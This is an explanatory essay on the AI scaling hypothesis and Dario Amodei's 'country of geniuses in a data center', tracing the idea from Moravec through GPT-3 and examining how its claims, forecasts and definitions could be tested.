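# The scaling hypothesis and the "country of geniuses in a data center": what they predict and how confident forecasters have been

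## What is the scaling hypothesis, and where did it come from?

The scaling hypothesis holds that simple learning methods are enough, or nearly enough, for AI to reach general intelligence if developers give them enough computing power, varied data and training time. New ideas matter much less on this view. For decades only a small minority of researchers believed it. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, was an early believer, and he bases his forecasts of what AI will soon be able to do on it.

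### The basic terms

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The adjustable numbers in those calculations are its parameters. Some networks are built to continue a piece of text, such as "two plus two equals". Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the network then assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An untrained network spreads the probability thinly over the whole vocabulary, while a good one puts nearly all of it on "four".

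Loss measures how badly the network predicts. For a single token it is −log₂(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. If that token was "four" and the network gave it a probability of one half, the loss is 1 bit. If the probability was one in a thousand, the loss is about 10 bits. Researchers average this figure over a large body of text.

In pre-training, the first stage of training, the network predicts each next token in an enormous collection of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows. The model attempts a task, such as a long addition with the working shown, a grader scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

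In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023), Amodei gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the usual argument that predicting tokens can teach a network more than which words go together. He said that a network that reliably continues "two plus two equals" has to get the arithmetic right. Similarly, if a story has Mary put an object in a room and Chuck take it away unseen, a network can only predict what Mary will think by keeping track of what she knows.

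### Moravec and raw power

The idea is older than today's neural networks. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that AI research was making poor progress because its computers were about a million times too weak. He based this figure partly on a count of neurons. He calculated that 40 billion neurons, each able to switch state a thousand times a second, amounted to 40 trillion bits per second, about a million times the maximum for a PDP-10, a typical computer at the big AI laboratories. In a separate estimate based on eyesight, he calculated that matching the human visual system would take about 100,000 PDP-10s.

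Moravec compared AI research to early aviation. Designing an aircraft around a weak engine is miserable work, he argued, but "with enough power anything will fly", and the refinements can come later. The price of electronics had been falling tenfold every five years and seemed about to fall faster, so he expected a million dollars to buy human-equivalent hardware within ten years. He ended by accusing influential colleagues of "scientific snobbery" for assuming that understanding intelligence meant finding deep laws, when the real problems might be engineering ones of scale and complexity.

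A reply, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), came within weeks, filed under the initials of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. It expressed doubt that the ideas of the day would yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power, and said that existing computers might be enough if programmed well. But it conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include" Moravec's million-fold increase.

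The critic had the stronger case about the state of the art in 1976. Moravec claimed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known, and the critic called this false in the note. Nobody then had a general learning method that would keep improving with more compute, and without one a faster machine only runs a weak program faster. Moravec's date was also wrong. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) moved his forecast for cheap human-level hardware to the 2020s.

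### The Big Blob of Compute

Amodei came to the idea through his work on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu, which he joined in the mid-2010s. His task was to build the best system he could, and he had plenty of data and processors. When he added layers to the network, trained it for longer and gave it more data, the results improved in very regular patterns. He told Patel that he first thought this was peculiar to speech. Then Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI laboratory OpenAI, told him that the models "just want to learn", and over the next few years Amodei saw the same regularity in the video game Dota and in robotics.

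Not everyone around OpenAI held this view yet. In an email from its early years that OpenAI later published, one of them wrote that the field lacked key ideas and that massive computing clusters, though well worth having, "play a less important role".

Amodei set out the opposite view in an internal document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He described it to Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). Its message was that clever techniques matter little and that only a few things matter much. He thinks he listed seven:

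1. the amount of raw compute;
2. the quantity of data;
3. the quality of the data and its breadth;
4. the length of training;
5. an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting the next token or, in RL, reaching a stated goal;
6. and 7. two points about normalisation or conditioning, which keep the numbers inside the network in a workable range so that training stays stable.

Even in its boldest form, the hypothesis requires more than compute. It also requires broad data (item 3) and an objective worth optimising (item 5), both of which Moravec's argument lacked.

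No published copy of the document seems to exist, so outsiders have to rely on Amodei's memory of it. Its date is also uncertain. He says he wrote it in 2017, just after GPT-1 came out, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-1, its first GPT model, until June 2018. He may mean the period when GPT-1 existed only inside the company, since he speaks of his colleague Alec Radford working on it in 2017.

### The Bitter Lesson

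Rich Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, made the best-known public statement of a similar view in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Drawing on seventy years of AI research, he argued that general methods that can use more computation eventually overtake those built on human knowledge of a subject. The price of computation falls exponentially but looks fixed over the few years of a typical project, so researchers who want results in that time build their own knowledge into the program. This works for a while, but the gains level off, and general methods pull ahead as computation gets cheaper.

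Sutton's first example is chess, where the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge. Sutton concludes that search and learning are the two kinds of method that seem to scale without limit, and that researchers should build in only those.

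*The Bitter Lesson* interprets history and does not measure how much each ingredient contributed. Its computer vision example fits its argument less well than the others, because modern vision networks dropped most hand-made features but kept convolution, the reuse of one small filter across the whole image, which people designed. Rodney Brooks published a reply, *A Better Lesson* (2019), six days later.

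Sutton's thesis is also narrower than the scaling hypothesis. It is about which kinds of method work best in the long run, and one can accept it without believing that a text predictor will become generally intelligent if it is made large enough. According to Patel, Sutton is far from convinced by language models.

### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

The language models that OpenAI built between 2018 and 2020 tested the stronger claim. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of text, which Amodei remembers as mostly fiction and about a billion words. It needed extra training for each new task, but Amodei was impressed by how little it needed. He told Patel that a model that could predict text seemed to be "halfway to everywhere".

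OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and training data. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was still trained to predict the next word, using 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To filter for quality, the team used only pages linked in Reddit posts that other users had voted up. GPT-2 set records on several language tests without being trained on those specific tasks. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, it scored 70.7%, compared with a previous best of 63.7% and above 92% for people. It was still far behind specialised systems at translation and summarising, and it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

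Amodei credits generalisation to the breadth of the training data. He told Patel that before GPT-2, a model that got better at predicting fiction did not get much better at anything else, and that generalisation began only when models were trained on a wide range of text from the internet. He recalls giving the model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, in effect doing a crude linear regression that nobody had taught it. His explanation is plausible, but comparing GPT-1 with GPT-2 cannot confirm it, because OpenAI increased the size of the model and the amount and variety of its data all at once.

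GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. Its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations. The design had barely changed in two years, yet GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its input, without further changes to its parameters.

### Branwen's argument

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen took GPT-3 as strong evidence for a theory that most of the field had dismissed. Branwen's strong form of the theory is roughly that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data.

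The argument depends on the word "easiest." The network that continues sums can either store answers in a table or learn the procedure for addition. Branwen reckons that tens of thousands of table entries might fit in the space the procedure takes up, so on a small set of sums the network memorises the answers. But text from the whole internet contains far more sums than any table could hold, and at some point learning the procedure becomes the easier way to lower the loss. Branwen applies the same reasoning to data that contain enough slightly different tasks, where learning a general ability to work out a task from examples is easier than learning each task separately. This would explain what GPT-3 could do and GPT-2 could not.

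Some experiments with video games are consistent with the scaling hypothesis. Agents trained on hundreds of levels of the game CoinRun mastered those levels but got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to handle levels they hadn't seen.

Branwen also explains why a small drop in loss can matter so much. A random guesser needs 8 bits per character. Knowing how often each letter and the space occur lowers this to about 5, and knowing how to spell lowers it to between 3 and 4. At about 2 bits, the sentences begin to make sense. After that, each gain is tiny. Always choosing correctly between "he" and "she", for example, saves less than 0.02 bits per character. Branwen estimates that people need about 0.7. The remaining gap between a fluent model and a person comes mostly from rare passages that require logic, common sense or an understanding of other people's motives, so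 the last fractions of a bit are the hardest to gain and matter most.

None of this proves that a real network will learn to reason. The necessary text might not exist, or the network might need to be impossibly large or might only ever absorb facts. Branwen had long found the argument too much like a magic trick, but was persuaded when GPT-3 continued the trend set by smaller models. Branwen had expected the gains to fade by about 100 billion parameters. There was still no settled theory of why scaling works, and in 2023 Amodei told Patel that "we still don't know".

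### Why few laboratories believed it in 2020

The GPT-3 paper caused little excitement. Branwen's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) describes a consensus that it was disappointing, because OpenAI had trained a model more than a hundred times larger than its previous one and got moderate gains on standard tests. The training run cost perhaps $5 million, extravagant for machine learning at the time but trivial compared with the budgets of large scientific projects.

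Google had the money and the hardware to do the same. Branwen thought that its research group Google Brain was too tied to near-term products, and that its other laboratory, DeepMind, held a "weak scaling hypothesis". On that view, general intelligence requires researchers to find the right algorithms for the brain's functions one module at a time, and each module may then need a great deal of compute. OpenAI was smaller and could not win a race to find those algorithms, so it had less to lose by betting on size.

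This is an outsider's guess at other people's motives, but their behaviour fits it. Five months after GPT-3, Branwen could find no comparable model near its size from any other laboratory. By 2022 both Google groups had made scaling a priority, and Branwen noted that critics had moved from calling the results absurd to calling them obvious.

Amodei told Patel that even he had wondered in 2020 whether adding RL would be a better use of compute than further pre-training, because GPT-3 seemed to have learned so much about language already. Pre-training kept producing gains for longer than he had expected. In 2026 he told Patel that RL showed the same steady gains with scale, first on mathematics contests and then on a wide range of other tasks, and that his hypothesis had not changed since the document.

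In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) called the system he expects from scaling "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", a name that stuck. He meant millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, each able to work alone or with the others.

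## What does the hypothesis predict, and what would refute it?

People use the name "scaling hypothesis" for at least four claims:

1. The loss claim: a model's loss falls predictably as its training compute grows.
2. The ability claim: models with lower loss are better at a broad range of tasks.
3. The sufficiency claim: scaling up known methods will reach human-level ability or beyond, without a fundamentally new idea.
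4. The timing claim: compute will grow fast enough for this to happen by a given date.

Each claim can fail even if the ones above it hold, so "scaling has hit a wall" means little unless the speaker says which claim has failed.

### What would count against each claim

The loss claim is the easiest to test because it comes with a formula. OpenAI's researchers put the loss of the GPT-3 family at 2.57 × C^(−0.048), where C is the training compute in units of about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen used the formula to get a loss of 1.73 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) for GPT-3 and 1.24 nats for an imagined successor with a thousand times the compute. If a laboratory had trained that successor on enough data and measured a loss of 1.5 nats, the formula would have been wrong. The loss must eventually stop falling, because text contains some randomness that no model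 can predict. A plateau counts against the claim only if it happens well above the floor set by that randomness, and nobody knows exactly where the floor is.

The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, call this the weak version of the hypothesis, which is different from the "weak scaling hypothesis" that Branwen ascribed to DeepMind. They judge their weak version falsifiable but uninteresting by itself, since few people would care about the curve if lower loss brought no new abilities. In a November 2024 podcast, Amodei called the formulas "empirical regularities" rather than laws of nature, and said he would bet on them continuing but wasn't certain (Bloomberg, quoted in Willison 2024).

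The ability claim would fail if loss kept falling while scores on a wide range of unrelated tasks did not improve. It is hard to test because its supporters rarely say which ability will appear at which scale. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that average loss is very predictable but specific abilities are "much less predictable". Rushing and Gomez-Lavin think this is fatal to what they call the strong version, which holds that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. No result can contradict that version if nobody says in advance which abilities will emerge or when.

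Abilities appear in an odd order as models scale. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist noted in *gpt-4 prediction* (2022) that GPT models needed more scale to learn fairly simple arithmetic than to translate well between many languages. No GPT model could yet read Morse code, and nostalgebraist considered predicting that GPT-4 wouldn't either, but decided there was no basis for a guess. Formulas for predicting scores on particular tasks also have a poor record. Robertson, in *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws*, describes an analysis of 46 tasks by Lourie, Hu and Cho, who found reliable scaling only 39% of the time. In the other cases, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, or were mostly noise. Robertson questions how consistently people can sort such graphs into predictable and unpredictable. If the 39% figure is right, particular scores are hard to forecast, but it is weaker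 evidence against the ability claim, which only requires most abilities to improve eventually.

The choice of scoring also matters. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite work by Schaeffer and colleagues on arithmetic in GPT models. Performance seemed to jump when the researchers counted only fully correct answers, but not when they measured how far each answer was from the right one. A fair test therefore has to fix the tasks and the scoring before anyone trains the model.

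Human-level loss also doesn't show that a model has human-level abilities. Branwen had argued that if a model predicted every text as well as a person could, it would be hard to deny that it understood. But Buck, Fabien and Lawrence found in *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* that models had already overtaken people at predicting the next token while they still lacked many human abilities.

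The sufficiency claim would lose support if some important ability did not improve despite several large increases in compute, data and RL, and a new method then produced it with little compute. One model's failure shows little, because the next model may not share it. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander bet that better models would fix the muddled pictures that the image generator DALL-E drew from complicated descriptions. A reader had objected that DALL-E muddled them because it lacked any internal model of the world. A public bet like this is a good test of whether a flaw will go away, but a weaker test of whether scale removes it, since newer models usually differ in design as well as size.

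The timing claim fails if its date passes without the predicted AI, but that doesn't necessarily weaken the other three claims. Moravec's mistaken date, for example, did not show that computing power was unimportant. In *Will scaling work?* (2023), Patel argued that if language models kept improving with scale, AI able to automate most mental work could arrive by 2040 or much sooner. If they didn't, he thought reaching it would be much slower and harder.

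### From falling loss to AGI

One can believe that loss will keep falling and still doubt that AGI is near. In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), nost set out the enthusiasts' argument in four premises:

1. Loss will keep falling. More compute and data are enough to lower it, with no new concepts except perhaps in hardware, so somebody will do it.
2. Loss could fall all the way to the intrinsic entropy of text, the randomness left once a model has accounted for every pattern, however hard. It might instead stop at patterns that are too hard for the models. There was little evidence either way.
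3. Perfect prediction of text would take a large fraction of all human abilities. A model that can't write a textbook on an advanced branch of mathematics, or imitate a debate between leading economists, is still losing something on texts of that kind.
4. Falling loss makes models smarter fast enough to matter.

Only the premise about speed seemed wrong to nost. Suppose a text predictor does become an AGI at some scale. The trend in loss is urgent news if that takes ten times more compute, but it has no practical importance if it takes 10¹⁰⁰ times more. The abilities people care about might all depend on the last small reductions in loss, where the differences between models are too small to measure.

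Enthusiasts replied that GPT-3 was plainly smarter than GPT-2. nost wasn't sure, because the usual tests didn't separate a model's ability to work out what the tester wants from its ability to do it. Given a few worked examples in its input, GPT-3 did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. Either GPT-3 could do much more than the tests showed, or the extra size had added very little. Experiments by janus, another pseudonymous writer, suggested that GPT-3 could already translate competently from French, and that the examples mainly made clear that the task was translation.

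After reading tens of thousands of samples, nost concluded that larger models made sense for longer but then failed just as badly. In one GPT-3 summary of a Harry Potter film, Dumbledore dies and is later found in the hospital wing. In nost's forecast, future models would be very useful for routine language tasks but not "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not. They would get better at producing text that sounded like abstract reasoning but remain weak at it compared with their other abilities, and nost expected that "little will come of it".

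nost's reason, given in the comments, was that a person can try out a line of thought, judge it and throw it away, while a language model writes one token after another and continues from what it has written without revising it. The model is therefore already making a bad argument by the time it could detect the problem.

In the same comments, janus argued that small improvements can matter a great deal over many steps. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one error ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts (0.9¹⁰⁰). At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90% of the time. So a model can go from useless to dependable at a long task while its accuracy on each step rises gradually. nost had not considered this argument and thought it might explain why arithmetic had appeared so suddenly.

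The forecast about abstract reasoning held for some years but turned out to be wrong. As late as 2024, *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* cited every language model's poor performance on puzzles about rearranging coloured blocks as evidence against general reasoning. Then OpenAI released o1, which it trained with RL to write out long reasoning before answering. A follow-up post, *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners*, concluded that the new evidence should make everyone more confident that language models would scale straight to AGI. By December 2026, abstract reasoning was one of the things language models did best, especially in mathematics and programming.

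nost's diagnosis was better than the forecast based on it. Models like o1 can write that a step looks wrong and start again, which is the ability nost thought was missing. They gained much of it from RL that rewarded good answers, so their success doesn't show that lower pre-training loss would have been enough. nost also had doubts as early as November 2021, when a note added to the post mentioned preliminary results in which some abilities appeared suddenly at around 100 billion parameters, whereas the post had described smooth, unremarkable gains.

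nost's later forecast, that GPT-4 "won't be very useful" for at least a year after its commercial release, came with a simple check. OpenAI was projecting dramatic revenue growth for 2023 and 2024, and nost wrote that either the projection or the forecast would come true, but not both. The revenue growth came.

### The arithmetic of a chain

To expect human-level AI from scaling by a particular date, a forecaster needs all four of the original claims to hold. The probability of that is a product:

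P(loss) × P(ability, given loss) × P(sufficiency, given loss and ability) × P(timing, given the other three)

If the four links had probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, for example, each would be likely on its own, but the probability of all four would be only about 0.55. For an overall probability of 0.9, the links need to average about 0.974, the fourth root of 0.9. In 2026, Amodei told Patel he put the probability of a country of geniuses within ten years at 90%. If he relied on this chain alone, his doubt about each link could average only about 2.6%.

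Each probability must assume that the earlier links hold, because otherwise the forecaster counts the same doubt twice. Suppose the ability claim has a probability of 0.8, and the sufficiency claim has a probability of 0.8 if the ability claim is true and 0 if it is false. The overall probability of the sufficiency claim is then 0.64, which already includes the chance that the ability claim fails. Multiplying it by 0.8 again gives 0.51, which is too low.

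A forecaster can also make almost anything look unlikely by splitting the argument into more links. Ten links at 0.95 each multiply to only 0.60, but if they overlap, the later ones should be much closer to 1 given that the earlier ones hold. The product also covers only the scaling route. A new idea could still lead to AGI by the same date, so the chance of AGI by then is at least as high as the chance that scaling alone delivers it.

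### The charge that nothing could refute it

By late 2024, supporters were counting reinforcement learning, carefully chosen data and long reasoning as forms of scaling, and critics complained that supporters kept changing the hypothesis to avoid refutation. An opinion piece that OODA Loop excerpted that November said one scaling law had become three. It listed one for training, one for the further training that follows, and one for the time a model spends on each problem, and said the original "isn't really holding anymore".

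Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded part of this a month later. In a passage quoted by Willison, he wrote that larger models were gaining less on hard tests than their predecessors had. But he said scaling was continuing, and perhaps speeding up, if you also counted the compute a model uses after training. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge welcomed o1 as "a new paradigm". Taken literally, that phrase counts against the sufficiency claim, because a new paradigm sounds much like a fundamentally new idea.

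Amodei replies that the hypothesis was always this broad. He told Patel in 2026 that his original document "wasn't about the scaling of language models in particular". When he wrote it, other researchers were working on robotics, treating reasoning as a separate problem, and scaling up RL in games such as Go and Dota. His seven factors already included broad data and RL goals.

He gave this account after RL had succeeded, but *The Scaling Hypothesis*, published in 2020, supports it. It described OpenAI's bet as simple RL algorithms on top of large, simple networks. It also described a hypothetical agent that would practise thousands of tasks, including coding, and have at its core a model a hundred times larger, trained on text, video and robot data. RL and broader data were therefore clearly part of the idea before they were needed to save it. Long reasoning is a less clear case, because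 none of the seven factors mentions compute used while answering. One could call it a result of RL, since models learned to reason at length when that raised their scores, but that explanation came afterwards.

If the hypothesis allows any objective that scales, a stall in pre-training can never count against it, and every better training method seems to confirm it. In 2020 Branwen challenged sceptics to name the task and the number that would change their minds, and it is fair to ask the same of believers. Those who claim only that some scalable method will eventually succeed cannot name either, because no experiment can refute that claim.

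Narrower versions of the hypothesis can be tested. One held that pre-training alone would reach AGI. Clark's concession counts against it, though laboratories turned to RL before anyone had tested it fully, and Amodei says that pre-training still brings gains. Another version is limited to pre-training, RL, broad data and longer reasoning. It implies that performance should keep rising as developers spend more on RL across more kinds of task, so a general levelling-off would count against it. Patel pointed out that no scaling law for RL is publicly known, so outsiders cannot easily check the steady gains that Amodei reports.

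Some sceptics also made predictions that could be proved wrong. Newport's *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* argued that post-training could gradually improve products but could not keep producing large leaps in ability. The models of 2026 have shown this to be wrong.

Amodei has described how the sufficiency claim could fail. Models would master verifiable tasks, whose results someone can check quickly and reliably, such as writing a program that has to pass tests. But only part of that skill would carry over to planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR or writing a novel. He told Patel that he already saw substantial carry-over and was almost certain the rest would follow. A gap that lasted through several more generations of larger models would be strong evidence against the claim.

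## What would count as a country of geniuses in a data center?

Amodei uses the phrase to summarize six properties, and he calls a system with all six "powerful AI". His definition is more specific than most in this field, but several parts are loose enough that two people watching the same system could disagree about whether it qualified.

### The six properties

The first property is intelligence. The system has to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and Amodei names biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It should be able to prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch. Programming and mathematics have no Nobel Prize, so the standard there has to be something like the best people in the field. Unsolved theorems also range from minor problems that nobody has tried to solve to ones that mathematicians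 have worked on for a century. A fair test would fix the fields and problems in advance, give the problems to both the system and leading specialists, and have experts judge the results without knowing whose they were. It would also have to specify whether the system must surpass Nobel winners or only match them, since Anthropic's advice to the US government in March 2025, quoted by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, set the lower bar of "matching or exceeding" their abilities.

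Second, the system has every interface a remote worker has: text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, and the internet. Amodei adds that it must use them more skilfully than the best humans in the world, for tasks that include directing experiments, giving people instructions and making videos. Taken literally, this means the system would have to beat the best film-makers, since this property lacks the qualifier "most" that softens the first.

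A real job makes a better test than a list of tasks. Patel suggested video editing for his own show, which he could judge himself. His editors spend months learning what he and his audience like, and he asked when an AI would be as good as an editor six months into the job. Amodei replied that a country of geniuses could do it by studying earlier edits, reading reactions online and asking the staff questions. The test is fair if the system gets only what a new employee would get.

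Third, the system can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and finish it alone, asking for clarification when a smart employee would. Amodei doesn't say whether he means the time the system takes or the time a person would take. A copy running at ten times human speed would do ten weeks of human work in one week. He doesn't give a success rate either, and the length of task a model can handle depends heavily on the rate required. In November 2025, Redwood Research extended the trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, to the end of 2026. The trend pointed to models succeeding half the time on tasks that take a person 16 hours, but 80% of the time only on tasks that take 3 hours.

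How much human help the system gets also matters. The investor Tunguz, citing OpenAI's figures, writes that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Such successes are useful but not autonomous work. A fair test would therefore state the task length in human working time, the success rate and how much help the system may have.

The fourth property is control of physical things. The system can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and needs no body of its own. Amodei doesn't specify how skilled it must be, so starting a connected 3D printer and performing surgery with a remote-controlled robot would both seem to count. When Patel objected that people can learn to operate today's robots remotely but models can't do it productively, Amodei guessed that robotics might take another year or two after the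 country of geniuses, so he evidently doesn't require mastery of robots. One could test this property by giving the system and an experienced scientist the same remote controls for the same laboratory and comparing their results.

The fifth criterion is numbers and speed. The resources that trained the model can run millions of copies of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei based the speed on the systems of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. He acknowledges that slow software or the physical world may hold the copies back, so the figure describes how fast they think and write but is a poor guide to how soon they finish a job. Testing this criterion would mean counting how many copies can run at once without any loss of quality.

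Finally, the copies can work separately on unrelated tasks or together on one, as people would, perhaps with some groups trained further for particular kinds of work. Cooperation is harder to check than separate work, because copies of one model may share blind spots, and adding copies doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. The obvious experiment is to give a large project to one copy, then to a hundred, then to ten thousand, and measure how much the result improves.

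Redwood Research tried to replace all this with work that people can observe. On its reading, powerful AI could do the following with little or no human help:

- carry out AI research and development, at least about as fast as people would;
- do the remote part of scientific research at most companies and laboratories in most relevant fields;
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

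There would also be enough copies to do a substantial share of America's remote white-collar work, perhaps more than a quarter. Redwood would count Anthropic's forecast as clearly wrong if AI obviously could do none of the three by the start of July 2027. These criteria are an improvement because an employer can tell whether a job is getting done more easily than anyone can compare a model's intelligence with a laureate's. But Redwood points out that a company might keep its best models to itself, and outsiders would then have to wait for the evidence.

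### How many copies could run?

The fifth property is the only one that a short calculation can check. For each token, a model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so generating a token takes about 2N operations for a model with N parameters. Training costs about three times as much per token, because the algorithm also has to work out how to adjust each parameter. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations. A cluster that finishes in T seconds performs 6ND/T operations a second, and if it switches to generating text it can produce

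(6ND/T) ÷ 2N = 3D/T tokens a second.

The model's size cancels out because a larger model needs more compute per token but also a more powerful cluster to finish training in the same time.

If the cluster trained the model on 20 trillion tokens in 100 days, it could generate about 7 million tokens a second. That is enough to run 700,000 copies of the model at 10 tokens a second each, or 70,000 copies at 100.

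Comparing this with Amodei's definition requires a human speed in tokens. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2025, assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, a little over 8 a second. On that measure, the 700,000 copies run only slightly faster than a person thinks, and the 70,000 copies run about twelve times faster. Even at the bottom of Amodei's speed range, the cluster runs far fewer than millions of copies.

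Amodei's own measure gives a higher count. If a page has about 600 tokens, writing one in 20 seconds takes 30 tokens a second, and the cluster could run about 230,000 copies at that speed. But models now use many of their tokens to reason before they answer, so thinking speed is probably the fairer comparison.

Chips are less efficient at generating text than at training, which is one of several important things the calculation leaves out. In training, they process many tokens at once, but they generate each reply one token at a time, and for each token they have to fetch the model's parameters and its stored record of the earlier text from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many tokens a second Kimi K2.6, a leading open model, could generate on all of the world's newest Nvidia chips at the end of 2025. The estimate was 20 billion with 8,000 tokens of input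 per request, but only 500 million with 128,000. A copy halfway through a week-long project has a lot to keep track of, so the lower figure is more relevant to a country of geniuses.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, raises the estimated number of copies, since the formula covers only pre-training. If a developer spends as much compute on RL as on pre-training and still finishes both in 100 days, the cluster must be twice as powerful and can run twice as many copies.

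A company can also use all its clusters together. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for serving users. Epoch had earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If both proportions held in the same year, the final runs used less than a quarter of the company's compute, and all its clusters together could run more than four times as many copies as the compute used for those runs. Amodei's phrase "the resources used to train the model" could mean either the cluster for the final run or everything that led up to it.

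Published estimates of today's AI workforce are very rough. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's models produced around 19 trillion tokens a day in late 2025. At 240,000 tokens per worker per day, that equals about 80 million digital workers. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that took a person an hour, which implies between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods into an estimate of 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a blog post on 01.me, estimated 6.8 million for the whole world, partly by dividing the industry's revenue by the cost of running one worker. The two figures are close only by coincidence, because the first covers one company's hardware, while the second is a global total that defines a worker differently. Both estimates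 cover only tasks that existing models can do, so they don't measure the number of geniuses.

In January 2026, Amodei (2026) repeated his definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* with its "millions" unchanged, but also asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. The press treated this as a forecast. The headline on Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*, attributed the brainpower of 50 million laureates to every AI cluster. Amodei had not claimed this; he was setting up a question about what a national security adviser should worry about. He was also careless about speed, writing that AI can operate hundreds of times faster than people but then supposing that the imagined country could take ten actions for each of ours.

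Fifty million copies running at ten times human thinking speed would have to generate about 4 billion tokens a second, 600 times what the cluster above could produce. The newest Nvidia chips could together have done this at the end of 2025 if the model were no larger than Kimi K2.6 and worked with short inputs. The copies would have been spread across a large share of the world's data centers.

### AGI, transformative AI and superintelligence

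Amodei avoids the term AGI because he finds it imprecise and burdened with hype and science fiction. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* remarks that others might use "AGI" for what he calls powerful AI. The terms AGI, superintelligence and transformative AI overlap but measure different things. AGI refers to the range of a system's abilities, which covers roughly everything a human mind can do. Superintelligence refers to the level of those abilities, and usually means a system far better than the best people at almost everything. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, typically a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, regardless of how the system works.

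Suppose a company builds a model that can learn and do any office job as well as an ordinary employee, but each copy needs so much hardware that only a thousand can run at once. Many people would call this model AGI, but it isn't powerful AI, because it isn't a genius and there are too few copies, and a thousand extra office workers would not transform the economy.

If millions of copies of another model could outthink Nobel winners in most sciences, but none could learn a new job over several months as a person does, that model might meet Amodei's definition and still fail a strict definition of AGI. He told Patel that learning on the job might be unnecessary, because broad training and a very long input could be enough to produce the country of geniuses. If governments kept those geniuses locked away, they would be powerful but not transformative. Forecasters who use different terms can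 therefore give different dates even when they agree about the technology.

### What the geniuses could not do at once

Amodei rejects the idea that such a country would transform the world within days, and also the idea that it would add very little. He asks what the "marginal returns to intelligence" are, meaning how much being smarter helps with a particular task. His comparison is with an air force, which gains little from more pilots once it has run out of planes. He lists five things that can run short or get in the way:

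- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow no faster for a clever experimenter, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so that even an enormous increase in computing power lets one predict only slightly further ahead.
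- People impose limits through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
- Physical laws set limits that nobody can remove.

Some of these limits should loosen with time. The geniuses might, for instance, invent a laboratory method that replaces an animal experiment, or help build a better particle accelerator. But they would meet the limits at once, even in their own industry, because they couldn't physically build data centers. In September 2026, Anthropic's Tom Brown told a US official that data center construction, held up by shortages of power and labour, was "the bottleneck for all of our progress", according to IANS's *Build data centres to win AI race* (2026). Brown was asking governments to make building easier, so he had a reason to stress the point.

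A formula known as Amdahl's law gives a sense of how much such delays matter. If AI does a fraction p of a project's work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

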